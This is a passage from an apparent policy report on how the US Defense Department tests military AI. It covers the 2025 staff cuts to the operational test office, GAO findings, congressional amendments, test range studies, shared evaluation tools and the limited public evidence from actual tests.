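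The remaining analysts told GAO that they had taken on more programs, often outside their fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. In 2024 the Defense Science Board had used electronic warfare as its example of a field where AI must adapt too quickly for people to intervene. An analyst who does not know how radar jamming works would struggle to judge whether the limits on such a system are safe.

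According to GAO, the order also cut off analysts' access for about two months to the office's central collection of test data, which the Institute for Defense Analyses manages under contract. Continuous testing depends on comparing new results with earlier ones, so even a short loss of access can delay an evaluation. GAO asked whether the DoD needs its own repository.

Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging". The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicted that the money wasted on faulty weapons would far exceed the savings. That may prove true. GAO's audit found an increased risk of undocumented faults, but it did not confirm that any weapon had reached troops with a fault the smaller office had missed.

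#### How Congress responded

In December 2025 Congress amended the law that establishes the director's office. Under section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, the secretary must request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, according to the notes to the law on Counsel Stack. The amendment helps the director argue for a larger budget, but it sets no minimum for staff or money. The secretary, who made the cuts, can therefore decide how much is enough.

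Congress also wanted a report, within 60 days of the fiscal 2026 appropriations act, on how the reorganization had affected testing. The office had not submitted it by May 2026. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). They asked 26 questions, including which studies had informed the order and how the DoD would replace the lost expertise. They also noted that the DoD had acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, had a role in the internal review.

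### Test ranges

The operational test director's office had asked the National Academies for two studies of the ranges. The first, *Necessary DoD Range Capabilities to Ensure Operational Superiority of U.S. Defense Systems* (2021), found that the ranges had too little capacity, aging equipment and limited means of testing advanced technology. The ranges were designed to test one weapon at a time. In a future war, a satellite might find a target, an Army computer choose the weapon and a Navy ship fire it, but the ranges were not set up to test this whole chain.

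Unconnected test ranges make it hard to see how an AI error spreads from one system to another. If a classifier mistakes a truck for a missile launcher, testers can record the mistake on a range that tests only the classifier. With a connected range, they could also see whether an Army computer would detect the error or pass it on to a ship.

The DoD judges programs partly by how quickly they spend their money. The committee also asked it to exempt test modernization programs from the usual spending benchmarks for two years, or at least to lower them. For example, a range that receives $40 million for a new simulator might spend only $5 million in the first year, while it designs the simulator and chooses a contractor, and budget officials could conclude that it needs less money. Unlike most of the studies' recommendations, this one could help without a larger budget.

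The second study was classified, but the National Academies' *Enabling DoD's Test Ranges and Infrastructure to Meet Threats and Operational Needs* (2022) summarizes it for the public. The committee said that physical technologies, such as hypersonic aircraft, mainly needed more test resources, while fast-changing software, such as AI, needed operational testers to join early and adapt their plans as it changed. The committee's main proposal was to link ranges and simulators in different places so that real and simulated forces could take part in one large test. This would also reveal less to foreign spies than a large outdoor exercise.

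The committee named the Joint Simulation Environment, the F-35 simulator, as a building block for the connected range. The simulator now works and is the clearest example of progress toward that range, but it does not provide the varied roads, weather and crowds needed to test a robotic truck. The backlog of unfunded range construction remained when the Defense Science Board reported two years later.

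In 2026 the House Armed Services Committee published a proposal for the fiscal 2027 defense bill. It would create a central repository of test assets across the country, including those of universities and companies, and let the Test Resource Management Center set up regional test hubs. The repository could help a program find an idle range, but it would not add new ranges. POGO, a private watchdog group, reported that the House passed its version of the bill 216 to 212 on July 22, and said in September that Congress had not yet agreed on a final text.

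Commercial AI has added to the demand. In May 2026 the DoD raised from one to eight the number of companies whose most advanced AI models it allows on its most highly classified networks. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argued that the department had not expanded its evaluation staff and infrastructure to match. They also pointed out that the White House's June memorandum on AI called for reliable and controllable systems but neither named an office to ensure this nor directed funding for it.

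### Shared test tools

In 2021, a National Academies committee recommended that the Test Resource Management Center keep supporting a project called Assured Development and Operation of Autonomous Systems. It also recommended that the center give priority to common standards, measurements and scenarios for testing AI and autonomy. The committee added that AI and autonomy may need different test methods.

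Common scenarios would be particularly useful because testers could use them to compare products. If one company tests its robotic truck at 200 rainy intersections and another uses 200 dry ones, a tester can't tell much from the failure rates about which truck is better. Running both trucks through the same 400 would allow a direct comparison. The center would have to keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly, so it would still need a steady budget after completing the first set.

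The CDAO's test software and guides partly filled the gap in tools, but in GAO's survey a Marine Corps respondent reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. If a classifier was trained on secret drone video, a tester cannot copy the video to an unclassified network to use a tool there. The DoD has to approve and maintain a separate copy of the tool on the classified network, which can be expensive even if the software is free to download.

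An Air Force respondent also said that companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. More money alone may not solve this problem. The Air Force could still test such a model with its own pictures, but would have more trouble finding out why it failed. Buyers have to secure access to information about the model by contract before delivery, when they have the most bargaining power.

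GAO's December 2025 audit of weapons testing made 13 recommendations, including wider use of digital twins, which need software and people to keep them accurate. The DoD agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, according to GAO. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the department had not yet addressed any of the 13.

### Research for the testers

The operational test director's office also supported university research. Virginia Tech led the work described in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), from the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, a partnership of several universities. The money came through a contract with the under secretaries for research and engineering and for acquisition and sustainment.

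Many of the tasks match problems the advisory studies had described. The researchers worked on digital twins, AI for electronic warfare, a guide to good practice in AI testing, and ways to test whether an optical sensor works in real-world conditions. Another task concerned Coverage of Data Explorer, a tool that deals with how well a data set covers the conditions in which a model may be used.

Coverage is simple to calculate once testers have listed the conditions. If sonar images vary by three types of seabed, four noise levels and two kinds of sonar, there are 24 combinations. A tester who finds images for only 18 knows which six to collect next. The calculation is an inexpensive way to find gaps before a test begins, but it cannot reveal a condition nobody listed, such as a new coating on the mine.

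This research only partly meets MITRE's request for an early-stage program on validating AI. The university work included new methods, but it was a collection of tasks for one test office. The 2024 report covers the contract's first "option year," an extension the government can choose to buy. That arrangement suits a guide or a prototype better than a scientific question that may take ten years.

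One of the research's three named sponsors was the acting head of the test office's directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which the office eliminated after the 2025 order. The research could continue because the contract belonged to other parts of the DoD. But a researcher who finds a better way to test a classifier needs someone in the test office to try it on a real program, and the office now has fewer people to do that.

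### Recommendations that lost their owners

Several offices that the advisers expected to act have closed or changed. In 2016, the Defense Science Board addressed two of its four testing recommendations to the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics. The DoD abolished that position in 2018 and split its duties between two under secretaries, one for research and engineering and one for acquisition and sustainment.

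| Recommendation | Original owner | What changed | Who could act in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require better engineering and early test budgets for software (Defense Science Board, 2016) | Under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics | The DoD abolished the position in 2018 | Two under secretaries, each with part of the old job |
| Develop a new approach to testing software that learns (Defense Science Board, 2016) | Operational test director, with the developmental test office | The director's office lost most of its civilian positions in 2025 | The same offices, with fewer operational test staff |
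| Classify AI uses by risk (Defense Innovation Board, 2019) | JAIC | The DoD closed it in 2022 | CDAO |

The 2018 split did the most damage to the board's plan. In 2016, one official could both set engineering policy and order program offices to budget for testing. After the split, one official was responsible for engineering and developmental testing and another for buying weapons, and each could reasonably have expected the other to begin.

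The CDAO was the JAIC's clear successor, but some questions about its authority remained. In November 2024 the DoD inspector general reported that the CDAO was late in issuing an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the DoD's AI strategy. The delay left other parts of the department without a clear definition of the CDAO's responsibilities and caused confusion between its role and the chief information officer's.

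The CDAO began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering in August 2025. Its chief had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, who can settle disputes between the armed services and the department's central offices. The change added a layer between the chief and the deputy secretary. It also put the CDAO's test software and the Test Resource Management Center's ranges under the same official, who could order the two organizations to work together, which MITRE had wanted to achieve through formal agreements. In the short term, however, the change led to the restructuring that CDAO officials gave as their reason for leaving Responsible AI positions empty.

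### Little public evidence from actual tests

The public has little way to check whether the DoD now tests AI as the studies advised. The operational test director's annual reports describe the testing of individual weapons, but they are no longer on the office's website. The law still requires an unclassified version for Congress, but that does not help outside researchers if the department does not publish it.

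Even a published report would need specific details to show whether a program had followed the advice. For a tank classifier, it would have to state whether testers used pictures the contractor had never seen, give separate results for familiar and new conditions, and describe what happened after the contractor retrained the model. Calling the classifier "effective" would not be enough. Project Maven's delayed update is still one of the best public examples, and it happened well before the 2024 manual.

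Meanwhile, the DoD is using AI in war. During the 2026 campaign against Iran, U.S. Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System software to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. That figure measures the system's speed, but to judge its quality, an outsider would also need to know how many proposed targets were wrong and how many of those mistakes people caught before a strike.

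The department had also set July 2026 as the deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that it had missed the deadline and made no public statement about the projects' status.
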